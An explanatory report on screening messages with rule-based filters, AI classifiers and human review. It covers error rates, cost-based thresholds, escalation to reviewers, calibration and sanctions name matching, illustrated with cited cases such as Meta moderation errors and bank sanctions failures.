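# Choosing Between AI Filters, Rule-Based Filters and Human Review in High-Stakes Message Screening

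## Message screening and its two kinds of error

Message screening means deciding whether to deliver each message that reaches a service, block it, hold it or take some other action. Banks screen payment orders, social media companies screen posts, and AI companies screen what people type to a chatbot and what it writes back.

Three cases illustrate the range. A firm orders a payment to a supplier whose name is one letter away from a name on a sanctions list, and the bank can pay, refuse, or wait until somebody checks. An Instagram user posts photographs of breast cancer symptoms under a Portuguese heading, and software trained to find nudity takes the post down. This case is real and appears in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot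 user writes late at night that they see no point in going on, and the service has a second or two to decide how to respond.

A screening service can deliver a message unchanged or with a label, such as the warning screen that covers a graphic image until the reader clicks through. It can hold the message until someone decides, or block it, which on a social network often means removing a post that is already up. It can also suspend the sender or alert someone, perhaps a crisis team or the police. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). One action can also lead to another. The Oversight Board warns that automatic removals count as violations and can pile up quickly enough to disable an account.

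### Rules, models and people

A rule-based filter applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as a list of forbidden words, a list of names, or a limit on how many messages an account may send per minute. It can also match known files by converting an image or video into a short string of characters, called a hash, and comparing it with the hashes of files that somebody has already judged. Anyone who can read a rule can predict what it will do, and some services choose rules for that reason. Yan's *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection* describes how Uber, which wanted to explain its decisions on payment fraud, used software to find patterns in past transactions and turned them into readable rules, which analysts checked before they went live. However, a rule covers only what its author thought of, so a word list that contains "covid" does not catch "c0vid".

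An AI filter uses a trained model, which may be a classifier or a large language model, to judge messages. To build a classifier, people label thousands of messages as harmful or legitimate, and training adjusts the model until it separates the two groups. The classifier then gives each new message a score, and the operator sets a threshold, the score at which the action changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it from the labelled examples. A large language model can instead take the policy text along with the message and return a label with its reasoning. The operator can then change the policy by editing the text.

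In human review, a person examines the message and can change what happens to it, so someone who only reads a log of finished decisions is not reviewing in this sense. A reviewer can draw on things outside the message, such as a phone call to the customer or knowledge of local slang. Reviewers also disagree with each other. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) argued for giving part of the work to a language model on the grounds that people interpret the same policy differently, that some take longer to absorb changes to it, and that constant exposure to harmful material wears reviewers down.

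Services often combine these methods in a sequence that Yan calls a cascade, starting with those that use the fewest resources. At Cloudflare, which shields websites from hostile traffic, simple rules classify about 15 percent of global traffic, and models handle the rest. Running hundreds of these rules takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 50 for a model. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, first blocks or slows accounts that post faster than a human could. It then checks posts against text-matching rules and shows any matches to users. Six user flags mark a post as spam. Stack Exchange later added an automatic system and let it cast three flags after trials showed it was accurate enough.

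On subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses two AI filters in sequence. Small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model examines only that. This saves computation, but the reasoning model never sees a harmful message that the classifiers miss. If the first stage passes on 95 percent of harmful messages and the second catches 90 percent of those, the pair catches 85.5 percent. The first stage therefore has to err towards flagging too much, and OpenAI chooses its classifiers accordingly.

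### When the decision takes effect

A screening system is autonomous to the extent that its decisions take effect before a person reviews them. The timing of the review matters more than the technology. A word list that deletes posts immediately is fully autonomous, unlike an advanced language model that only sorts a reviewer's queue.

A filter can act alone at some confidence levels and not at others. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at moderate confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. By setting those levels, the operator decides how much the filter does alone. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing content from Israel and Gaza. The classifiers removed a post showing the aftermath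 of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and the system automatically rejected the appeal based on a classifier score. The Oversight Board found that no person had reviewed the post at either stage.

Some automated decisions are easy to overlook. Delivering a message is also a decision, and in a large service almost nobody looks at the messages that a filter lets through. Holding a message is milder than blocking it, but a hold takes effect at once, and a held payment may already be late when the reviewer opens it. File matching can apply one human judgement to many posts. In a Colombian case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to Meta's bank of forbidden images, and the software then removed copies of it across the platform without anyone looking at the posts that contained it.

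### Counting the errors

Message screening can make two kinds of error. A wrongful block, or false positive, stops a legitimate message or its sender. A miss, or false negative, lets a harmful message through or leaves it without adequate action. A miss can therefore occur even when the filter works, as when it correctly flags a suicidal message that then sits unread in a queue all weekend.

Four rates describe message screening. Each is a share of a different group of messages, and mixing up those groups causes much confusion. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

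Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, and its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate ones. The table gives the results at two base rates.

| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate messages | 999,000 | 950,000 |
| Correct blocks | 950 | 47,500 |
| Misses | 50 | 2,500 |
| Wrongful blocks | 9,990 | 9,500 |
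| All blocks | 10,940 | 57,000 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 83.3% |

At a base rate of 0.1 percent, about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes. At 5 percent, the share falls to one in six. The filter is the same in both columns and the number of wrongful blocks is nearly the same, so the difference comes from the number of harmful messages there are to find. The higher base rate also raises the number of missed harmful messages from 50 to 2,500, because recall stays at 95 percent.

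The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

At the 0.1 percent base rate, precision can improve substantially only if the false-positive rate falls. Raising recall from 95 to 100 percent lifts precision only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. To make half of all blocks correct, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.095 percent, or roughly one legitimate message in 1,050. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. It concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the detector's performance. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while forgetting how rare the event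 is.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The filter in the first column is 99.0 percent accurate, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate. Kayyali warns that a platform can tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall, so the first question about such a figure is what it is a percentage of.

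*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) reports a week-long test of a filter on one user's mail. Of the 222 messages, 45 were junk. The filter caught 36 of these and wrongly flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate messages, giving a recall of 80 percent, a precision of 92 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent. Precision was high largely because a fifth of the mail was junk. If only 0.1 percent of messages were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of between 4 and 5 percent. Three errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate with confidence, but precision would clearly fall. The three errors were also mild. One was junk mail that somebody had forwarded as a curiosity, and the other two were news stories the user did not much care about.

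Harmful content is rare on large platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08 percent. Prevalence is only a rough guide to the base rate, because it measures what people still see after the filters have run. The same report puts the precision of Meta's removals at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, far above the 8.7 percent in the table.

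Meta's false-positive rate must therefore be very low, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms this. It reports that the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted that quarter, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures describe the same mistakes, the first as a share of all posts and the second as a share of removals, so the first makes the company look more careful. Neither shows how many mistakes there were, which can be a large number even when the rate is low. On 100 billion posts, an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 million wrongful removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines the number of wrongful removals as a separate measure. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled that number.

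All these figures depend on someone's judgement of which messages were harmful. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose in late 2025 from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the change to new reviewer training and workflows, which altered how people labelled the samples.

### From word lists to written policies

The oldest automatic filters looked for single words, sometimes with absurd results. Livingston (2002), in *Paul Graham provides stunning answer to spam e-mails*, recalls one that stopped the computer whenever the word "bomb" appeared. It was meant to keep children away from bomb-making instructions, but it also blocked students who were reading about the Unabomber. Simple rules can still catch much of the spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that the word "click" alone caught 79.7 percent of the spam in his personal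 collection, with 1.2 percent false positives. But after six months of adding rules, he found the last few percent no easier to catch, and stricter filters blocked more legitimate mail.

SpamAssassin, which Justin Mason wrote to replace an email-filtering script from the late 1990s, uses weighted rules. It gives each rule a number of points and declares a message spam if the rules it matches add up to a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls this default "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. In its example, a spam message matched several rules, including one for exclamation marks in the subject line, but got through because it scored only 1.3 points against a required 9.0. The guide also tells medical organisations to lower the points for drug-related words, because their legitimate mail is full of them.

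However, points have no natural meaning, so nobody can say how many a suspicious word deserves. Statistical filters replaced them with probabilities. Graham's program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then calculated the chance that a message containing the word was spam. For a new message, it combined the probabilities of the fifteen most telling words. Two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 together gave 99.97 percent, while words typical of ordinary mail, such as "tonight", lowered the figure. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, though Graham had both trained and tested it on his own mail. Hand-written rules usually gave only a yes or no, but Sahami and colleagues had already used probabilities to require 99.9 percent certainty before calling a message junk, because losing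 a real message is worse than reading an unwanted one.

Social media companies began using trained classifiers on a large scale in 2017, when Google announced that it would use them against extremist material. Large language models later allowed filters to work from written policies instead of labelled examples. In a procedure OpenAI published in 2023, policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set using only the policy text, and the experts review the disagreements and clarify any ambiguous wording in the policy. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. In 2025, it released models built to classify content from a written policy, which anyone could download.

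By 2026, language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and the company planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta still keeps certain decisions for people, including the final appeal against a disabled account and reports to the police, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

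## Pricing the errors and setting the thresholds

Sahami and colleagues required 99.9 percent certainty before their filter could label a message junk, which in effect treated losing one real message as being as bad as letting through 999 pieces of junk. An operator can also start by deciding how bad each kind of error is, then calculate the threshold from that.

### One threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, and suppose the filter's score is calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the messages scored 0.8 really are harmful. Call the cost of a wrongful block C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, delivering the message costs p × C_FN on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when

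(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, that is, when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

This is the two-action case of the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a wrongful block carries a loss of 50 and a missed harmful message carries a loss of 5,000. The threshold for blocking is then 50 ÷ (50 + 5,000), or about 0.0099. The filter should therefore block a message that has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, even though 99 out of 100 such messages are legitimate. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably genuine. Only the ratio of the two losses matters here, so losses of 1 and 100 would give the same threshold.

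The right threshold can differ from one message to the next. In Elkan's card example, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 percent of the amount if it approves a genuine one. It should therefore refuse a payment of x dollars when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x) ÷ (40 + 1.02x), which is about 15 percent for a $100 payment and 3.8 percent for a $1,000 payment. A bank with a single threshold would refuse too many small payments or approve too many large ones.

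### Adding a reviewer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied a third option, declining to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces back to Chow a cost-based version in which the classifier abstains whenever the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. In message screening, abstaining means sending the message to a person, at a cost r that covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the wait.

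If the reviewer never errs, review costs r whatever the value of p. It beats delivering when p × C_FN > r, and it beats blocking when (1 − p) × C_FP > r. The operator should therefore

- deliver when p is below r ÷ C_FN,
- block when p is above 1 − r ÷ C_FP,
- send everything in between to review.

With r = 2, a message goes to human review if its probability of being harmful is between 0.0004 and 0.96. The two-action rule would block a message with an even chance of being harmful, at an expected cost of 25, whereas sending it to review costs 2.

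Review is most useful at the old threshold of 0.0099, where delivering and blocking have the same expected cost. That cost is C_FP × C_FN ÷ (C_FP + C_FN), or 49.5. If r is higher than that, no review band exists and the single threshold is the operator's best option. This ceiling on r is always below the smaller of the two error costs. A service whose wrongful blocks cost very little therefore has little use for reviewers, even if its misses are very costly, because it can block more messages instead.

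Real reviewers do err. Suppose they wrongly block a share a of the legitimate messages they see and miss a share b of the harmful ones. Review then costs r + (1 − p) × a × C_FP + p × b × C_FN. Setting this equal to the cost of delivering, and then to the cost of blocking, gives the new bounds:

lower bound = (r + a × C_FP) ÷ (a × C_FP + (1 − b) × C_FN)

upper bound = ((1 − a) × C_FP − r) ÷ ((1 − a) × C_FP + b × C_FN)

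For reviewers who wrongly block 5 percent and miss 10 percent, the lower bound is 4.5 ÷ 4,502.5, or about 0.001, and the upper bound is 45.5 ÷ 547.5, or about 0.083. The table gives the expected cost of each action at five values of p.

| p | Deliver | Block | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.005 | 25.0 | 49.8 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 | 250.0 | 47.5 | 2.0 | 29.4 |
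| 0.5 | 2,500.0 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 253.3 |
| 0.99 | 4,950.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 497.0 |

Most of the cost of reviewer error comes from missed harmful messages. At p = 0.5, these misses add 250 to the cost of every review, ten times what it would cost to block the message outright. If the reviewer's only errors were wrongful blocks, the upper bound would stay at about 0.96. So at these prices, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten harmful messages should not have the power to release one that is as likely as not to be harmful. This assumes that reviewers err equally often at every score. The section on human review discusses how often they err in practice.

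The condition for having a band at all also tightens, to r < (1 − a − b) × 49.5, or about 42.

### Putting numbers on the errors

Elkan notes that a cost need not be money and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Once review is included, though, the costs of a miss, a wrongful block and a review must all be in the same unit. To set them, it can help to ask how many wrongful blocks the operator would accept to prevent one miss (100 in the example) and how many reviews it would conduct to prevent one wrongful block (25).

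The price assigned to each error depends on whose losses count. When a bank wrongly stops a payment, the supplier waiting for the money suffers, and when it misses a scam, the victim may be someone who has never dealt with the bank. These losses may not appear in the bank's accounts, but they should be included in the price if screening is meant to prevent harm rather than protect the bank.

The cost of a wrongful block also depends on whether it is reversed. Suppose it costs 20 if it is reversed within a day and 80 if it never is. If half are reversed within a day and the rest never are, the average is 50. A faster appeals process would lower C_FP and so justify more blocking, but only if wrongly blocked senders use it.

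Rare catastrophes are harder to price, because a sample of past errors may not contain one. If 999 misses in 1,000 cost 1,000 each and the other costs 4,000,000, the average is about 5,000, and four-fifths of it comes from the single catastrophe. An operator who examined 500 past misses would have a 61 percent chance of finding no catastrophe. If the operator then priced a miss at 1,000, the single threshold would be 0.048, almost five times too high.

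If the service holds messages until review, delay matters mainly for legitimate ones, since nobody is worse off when a scam arrives late. Suppose the reviewer's time costs 2 and each delayed legitimate message costs another 10. With a perfect reviewer, the lower bound rises from 0.0004 to 0.0024, so the operator should deliver messages unchecked at up to six times the previous risk. If the service delivers first and reviews afterwards, harmful messages do damage during the wait, and the damage grows with every hour in the queue.

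Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a public dataset of German loan applicants, the cost table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged, whoever the applicant is. The 1 is a missed profit, and the table omits that same profit when the bank lends and the customer repays. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, since the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default is above one in six either way. It does make the total costs wrong, and operators use those totals to decide whether a system pays for itself.

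### When a language model should escalate

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies a price-based rule to content moderation. A language model first labels a text or video as violating a policy or not, or marks the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. A second, much simpler model then estimates the probability that the label is right, using the language model's output probabilities, its reported confidence and any "inconclusive" mark. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system acts on the label. Otherwise, a person decides. The researchers chose the threshold by trying a range of values on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest cost.

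On a public set of moderation texts, with GPT-4o mini as the labeller, this method sent 148 items to reviewers, compared with 331 for the best single measure of uncertainty. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38. Gains on a set of videos in 12 languages were smaller, and a few models showed none.

The dollar figures need care because the cost formula counts each caught error twice. It adds the cost of every error that slips through, then also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches. This is close to the accounting mistake in the German loan table. The published figures imply that the system caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test. Counting each remaining error and each review once gives a total cost of roughly $120, compared with $127 for never reviewing anything and over $200 for the best single measure. The second model was clearly better at picking out errors, but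 review barely paid for itself.

Bachar and colleagues gave both kinds of error the same cost and set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of it. When both errors cost the same, a review band exists only if a review costs less than half as much as an error, so a calibrated filter that always returned yes or no would never send a message to human review at these costs.

The estimated cost of an error is this low because it counts only the revenue lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. It omits harm to customers who stay and to people who aren't paying customers, such as someone whose post was removed or a viewer who saw something harmful. If these harms made an error ten times as expensive, a review would cost 6.4 percent as much as an error, and a perfect reviewer should see every message scored between 6.4 and 93.6 percent. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real penalties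 vary with severity. In a high-stakes service, the omitted harms may well make up most of the total cost.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models can weigh the costs themselves. Eight models made predictions, including whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass the case to a person. If the reviewer is always right and every error costs the same, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. For example, if an error costs four times as much as a review, the cutoff is 75 percent.

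By default, the models had very different cutoffs. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Two other models had estimated cutoffs above 100 percent, so they tended to escalate even when they were almost certain to be right. Telling GPT-5-mini about the four-to-one cost and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 percent. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation raised its share to almost 100 percent, but the prompt in that test included an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that estimate, the model produced its own, which was usually too high, and its score fell to about 84 percent. An operator can do the division outside the model without error, so the model only needs to supply a reliable probability.

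Sometimes the second opinion comes from a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a cutoff for handing over these decisions. Once the weaker model has finished its work, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. If q is 0.9 and γ is a tenth of L, the cutoff is 0.8. As with human reviewers, a less reliable second model should get fewer cases.

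### Harms that resist pricing

Some people will object to comparing a missed suicide message with the annoyance of a blocked message in a spreadsheet. They are partly right, because a figure like 5,000 looks more exact than it is, and the people who would bear the harm rarely get to choose the figure.

The usual statistical answer is to cap one error rate and minimise the other, which is called the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) contrasts this with minimising a weighted sum of the two errors, and mentions spam filtering as one use. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* explains that a clinic can cap either how many low-risk patients it treats unnecessarily or how many high-risk patients it overlooks. A crisis service might require its filter to miss no more than 5 percent of suicidal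 messages and then choose the threshold that flags the fewest others.

A cap still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* presents the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best rule under a cap is a threshold on how much more typical the message is of harmful mail than of legitimate mail. For a given base rate, this is the same as a threshold on p, and a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as a wrongful block. If the cap leads to a threshold of 0.002, the operator is treating one miss as being as bad as 499 wrongful blocks. If harmful messages then become ten times rarer, the same cap implies that a miss is about ten times as bad as before, relative to a wrongful block, even though nobody has decided that it should be.

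Outsiders can understand and check a cap, such as a promise to miss no more than 5 percent, and the operator can set it without knowing the base rate. But a cap on misses does not limit wrongful blocks, and an operator who caps both may find that no available filter meets both caps. It seems sensible to set the cap, calculate the price it implies, and ask whether anyone would defend that price in public.

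The operator also has to show, using only a sample, that the filter meets the cap. The 2011 paper notes that a trained filter can be guaranteed to meet its cap only with high probability. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows how to choose suitable thresholds from the order of the scores in held-out data. The same reasoning shows how much data is needed for a cap on misses. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the lowest score among n harmful test messages, so that the filter catches them all. The chance that its true miss rate is still above β is (1 − β)ⁿ. To be 95 percent sure of meeting a 5 percent cap, the operator needs 59 harmful messages. A 1 percent cap requires 299, and a 0.1 percent cap requires 2,995, which may be more than anyone has collected for a rare harm.

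### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold formulas assume that a score of 0.01 means one chance in a hundred, but raw scores often don't match the actual probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four specialised moderation models on about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, though most were small and none were recent.

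Hu corrected the models' scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number, chosen using labelled examples. For these models, the number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of the models' decisions, because Hu used a threshold of 0.5 and scaling never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. At a threshold of 0.0099, scaling can change many decisions. With a divisor of 9, a raw score of 0.001 becomes 0.32, so a message that looked safe to deliver is now far above the threshold.

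Even 0.32 still needs correcting for a real service, because about half of Hu's test items were harmful and in most services the share is much smaller. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds of each score by the odds of the new base rate and dividing by the odds of the old one. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, 0.32 becomes about 0.0005 and 0.99 becomes 0.09. The message that scored 0.32 is now safe to deliver under the rule for fallible reviewers, and the one that scored 0.99 falls just above the review band. The correction assumes that only the share of harmful messages has changed and that harmful messages themselves look the same as before.

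A well-calibrated filter can still miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, yet it missed 54 percent of the harmful items.

Temperature scaling needs labelled messages from the service itself, which a new service may not have. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) considers a substitute that estimates a model's bias from its response to inputs with no content, such as "N/A". If labels exist, the operator can skip the formulas and search directly for the thresholds that minimize the total cost of errors. Elkan recommends this for filters that rank messages correctly but give scores that are too extreme. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds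 for each class.

The lower bound is the hardest to check. At a score of 0.0004, only one message in 2,500 is harmful, so 25,000 labelled messages with that score would contain about ten harmful ones.

### When reviewers are scarce

The review band shows which messages are worth a person's time, but there may be far more of them than the staff can handle. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

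One remedy is to raise r until the queue fits. If a place in the queue costs 18 on top of the original 2, the band for a perfect reviewer narrows to between 0.004 and 0.60. This keeps the messages where review saves the most. With the example's prices, a perfect reviewer saves 47.5 on a message at p = 0.0099 but only 23 at p = 0.5. Many systems send reviewers the messages the filter is least sure about, those with p near 0.5, which wastes reviewers' time when one error is much worse than the other.

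Another approach sets in advance the share of cases that people will review. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, did this at the online retailer Wayfair, where models check whether product images follow the company's rules. They tuned their thresholds to send less than 20 percent of images to people, but the final test sent 21.7 percent. Accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 69.5 percent for a version without human review. However, the test counted every reviewed image as correct. If reviewers had misjudged one in ten, accuracy would have been about 80.6 percent.

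A fixed band or share also doesn't adjust to how busy reviewers are. On a quiet night they may sit idle while the filter makes mistakes just outside the band, and during a crisis the queue may grow so long that a review comes too late to help. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only when the loss that review could prevent, suitably weighted, exceeds the loss from making other posts wait. They estimate the second loss from the number of similar posts already in the queue. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that didn't account for congestion.

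They also point out that a filter that learns from reviewers' decisions gets no new labels for posts it never sends to them, so it can keep getting a whole type of post wrong without anyone noticing. Their system therefore reserves some reviews for the posts whose labels would improve the filter most, even if those posts would themselves benefit little from review.

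## When fixed rules are enough

A fixed rule needs no training data or calibrated score. It works well when the operator can write down exactly what to stop. Much of the evidence comes from sanctions screening, where governments publish lists of people and companies whose money banks must not handle.

### Exact matches, hashes and patterns

The simplest rule acts only when part of a message exactly matches an entry on a list, so even a trivial difference defeats it. In 2015, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added a Slovenian software company to its sanctions list as "SIS d.o.o." ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd"). Apple, which sold the company's apps, had it on file as "SIS DOO". According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple's screening tool failed to match the two names, and Apple made 47 payments for the apps while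 the company was on the list. Apple took two years to notice, even though the address in its records also matched the listed one. It later settled for $466,912.

Converting both names to lower case and removing the full stops would have made them identical. This kind of tidying, called normalisation, usually comes before any comparison.

Hash matching does the same job for files. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel of an image changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash summarises the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. The operator must decide how large a difference between hashes to tolerate, and a high limit will match some unrelated images.

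A keyword pattern describes a set of strings. For example, c[o0]vid matches both "covid" and "c0vid". An operator can also combine several patterns in weighted rules like SpamAssassin's.

### Measuring how alike two names are

Fuzzy matching gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. One common score uses the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

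Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, give the example of Mellat Insurance Company. "Mellat Ins. Co." is the same company, and "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a different one. Turning the full name into "Mellot Insurance Corp." takes these steps:

- replace the "a" in "Mellat" with "o" (1 edit),
- leave " Insurance Co" as it is (0 edits),
- turn "mpany" into "rp." by replacing "m" with "r", keeping "p", replacing "a" with a full stop and deleting "n" and "y" (4 edits).

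The distance is 5. The longer name has 24 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 5/24, or 79 percent. Getting to "Mellat Ins. Co." takes 11 edits, because most of "Insurance" and "Company" must be deleted, and the similarity is only 54 percent. A threshold of 75 percent would flag the wrong company and miss the right one. If the program first removes punctuation, converts capitals to lowercase, and expands "Co" to "company" and "Corp" to "corporation", the right company scores 75 percent and the wrong one 71 percent.

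Other measures fix particular weaknesses. Jaro-Winkler gives more weight to the start of a name. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them. Token set separates the words that two names share from the rest, which helps when one version lacks a middle name. Soundex compares how names sound. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* combines Jaro-Winkler with Soundex and lets users choose the threshold. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold, saying the choice depends on each user's own risk assessment.

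Company names are difficult to match because much of their text is generic. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) mentions a Russian company on the US list as "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA". Any other company with that prefix and a thirteen-letter name would be at least 67 percent similar to it, even if the names after the prefix had no letters in common.

### What rules offer

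A rule always produces the same result for the same input. Before putting it into use, the operator can run it on last year's messages and see exactly which ones it would have stopped. Rules also run in a tiny fraction of the time a language model needs, which matters for payments that have to go through in seconds.

When a filter applies a fixed rule, the rule is also the reason for the decision. For example, a bank can say that it stopped a payment because the recipient's name and date of birth match an entry on the UK list. A language model's stated reason may not match its decision. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three models on deciding whether bank customers were people on sanctions lists. One model wrongly cleared 24 listed people, although in 17 of those cases its own assessment of the name and date of birth meant that the customer should have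 been sent to an investigator.

### How rules fail

Innocent text can look like forbidden text. In 2016, a Chase Bank customer in San Francisco paid his dog walker $374 and typed the dog's name, Dash, in the memo line. FOX 5 DC's *Terrorism concerns* reports that the payment didn't arrive and the bank asked him to explain what "Dash" meant. Adding one letter turns "Dash" into "Daesh", another name for Islamic State, so the two are 80 percent similar. Chase later released the payment, according to NDTV.

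Different people can have identical names. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. A matching program scored the pair 0.98, although the men have different fathers and national ID numbers.

A word rule also cannot distinguish using a word from mentioning it. If a social network blocks a slur, it also blocks a complaint in which a victim quotes the slur. A bank that searches payment references for "Iran" will stop payment of an invoice for a seminar on Iran sanctions.

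Spelling variants cause filters to miss listed names. In February 2023, a former Russian politician on the UK sanctions list opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, using a British passport that spelled his name differently. According to the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI, 2026), the forename had one changed and one added letter, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one changed letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig spells the surname Ovsyannikov, while Comsure's *£160K Sanctions Slip-Up* (2026) spells it Ovsiannikov. Those two spellings are 91 percent similar. The missing middle name would affect a plain edit-distance score more, because each of its letters counts as a deletion.

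The bank's sanctions screening raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383, according to the law firm BCLP. A separate check for politicians and other prominent people flagged the customer, but the reviewer mistook his removal from the EU's list for removal from the UK's. OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

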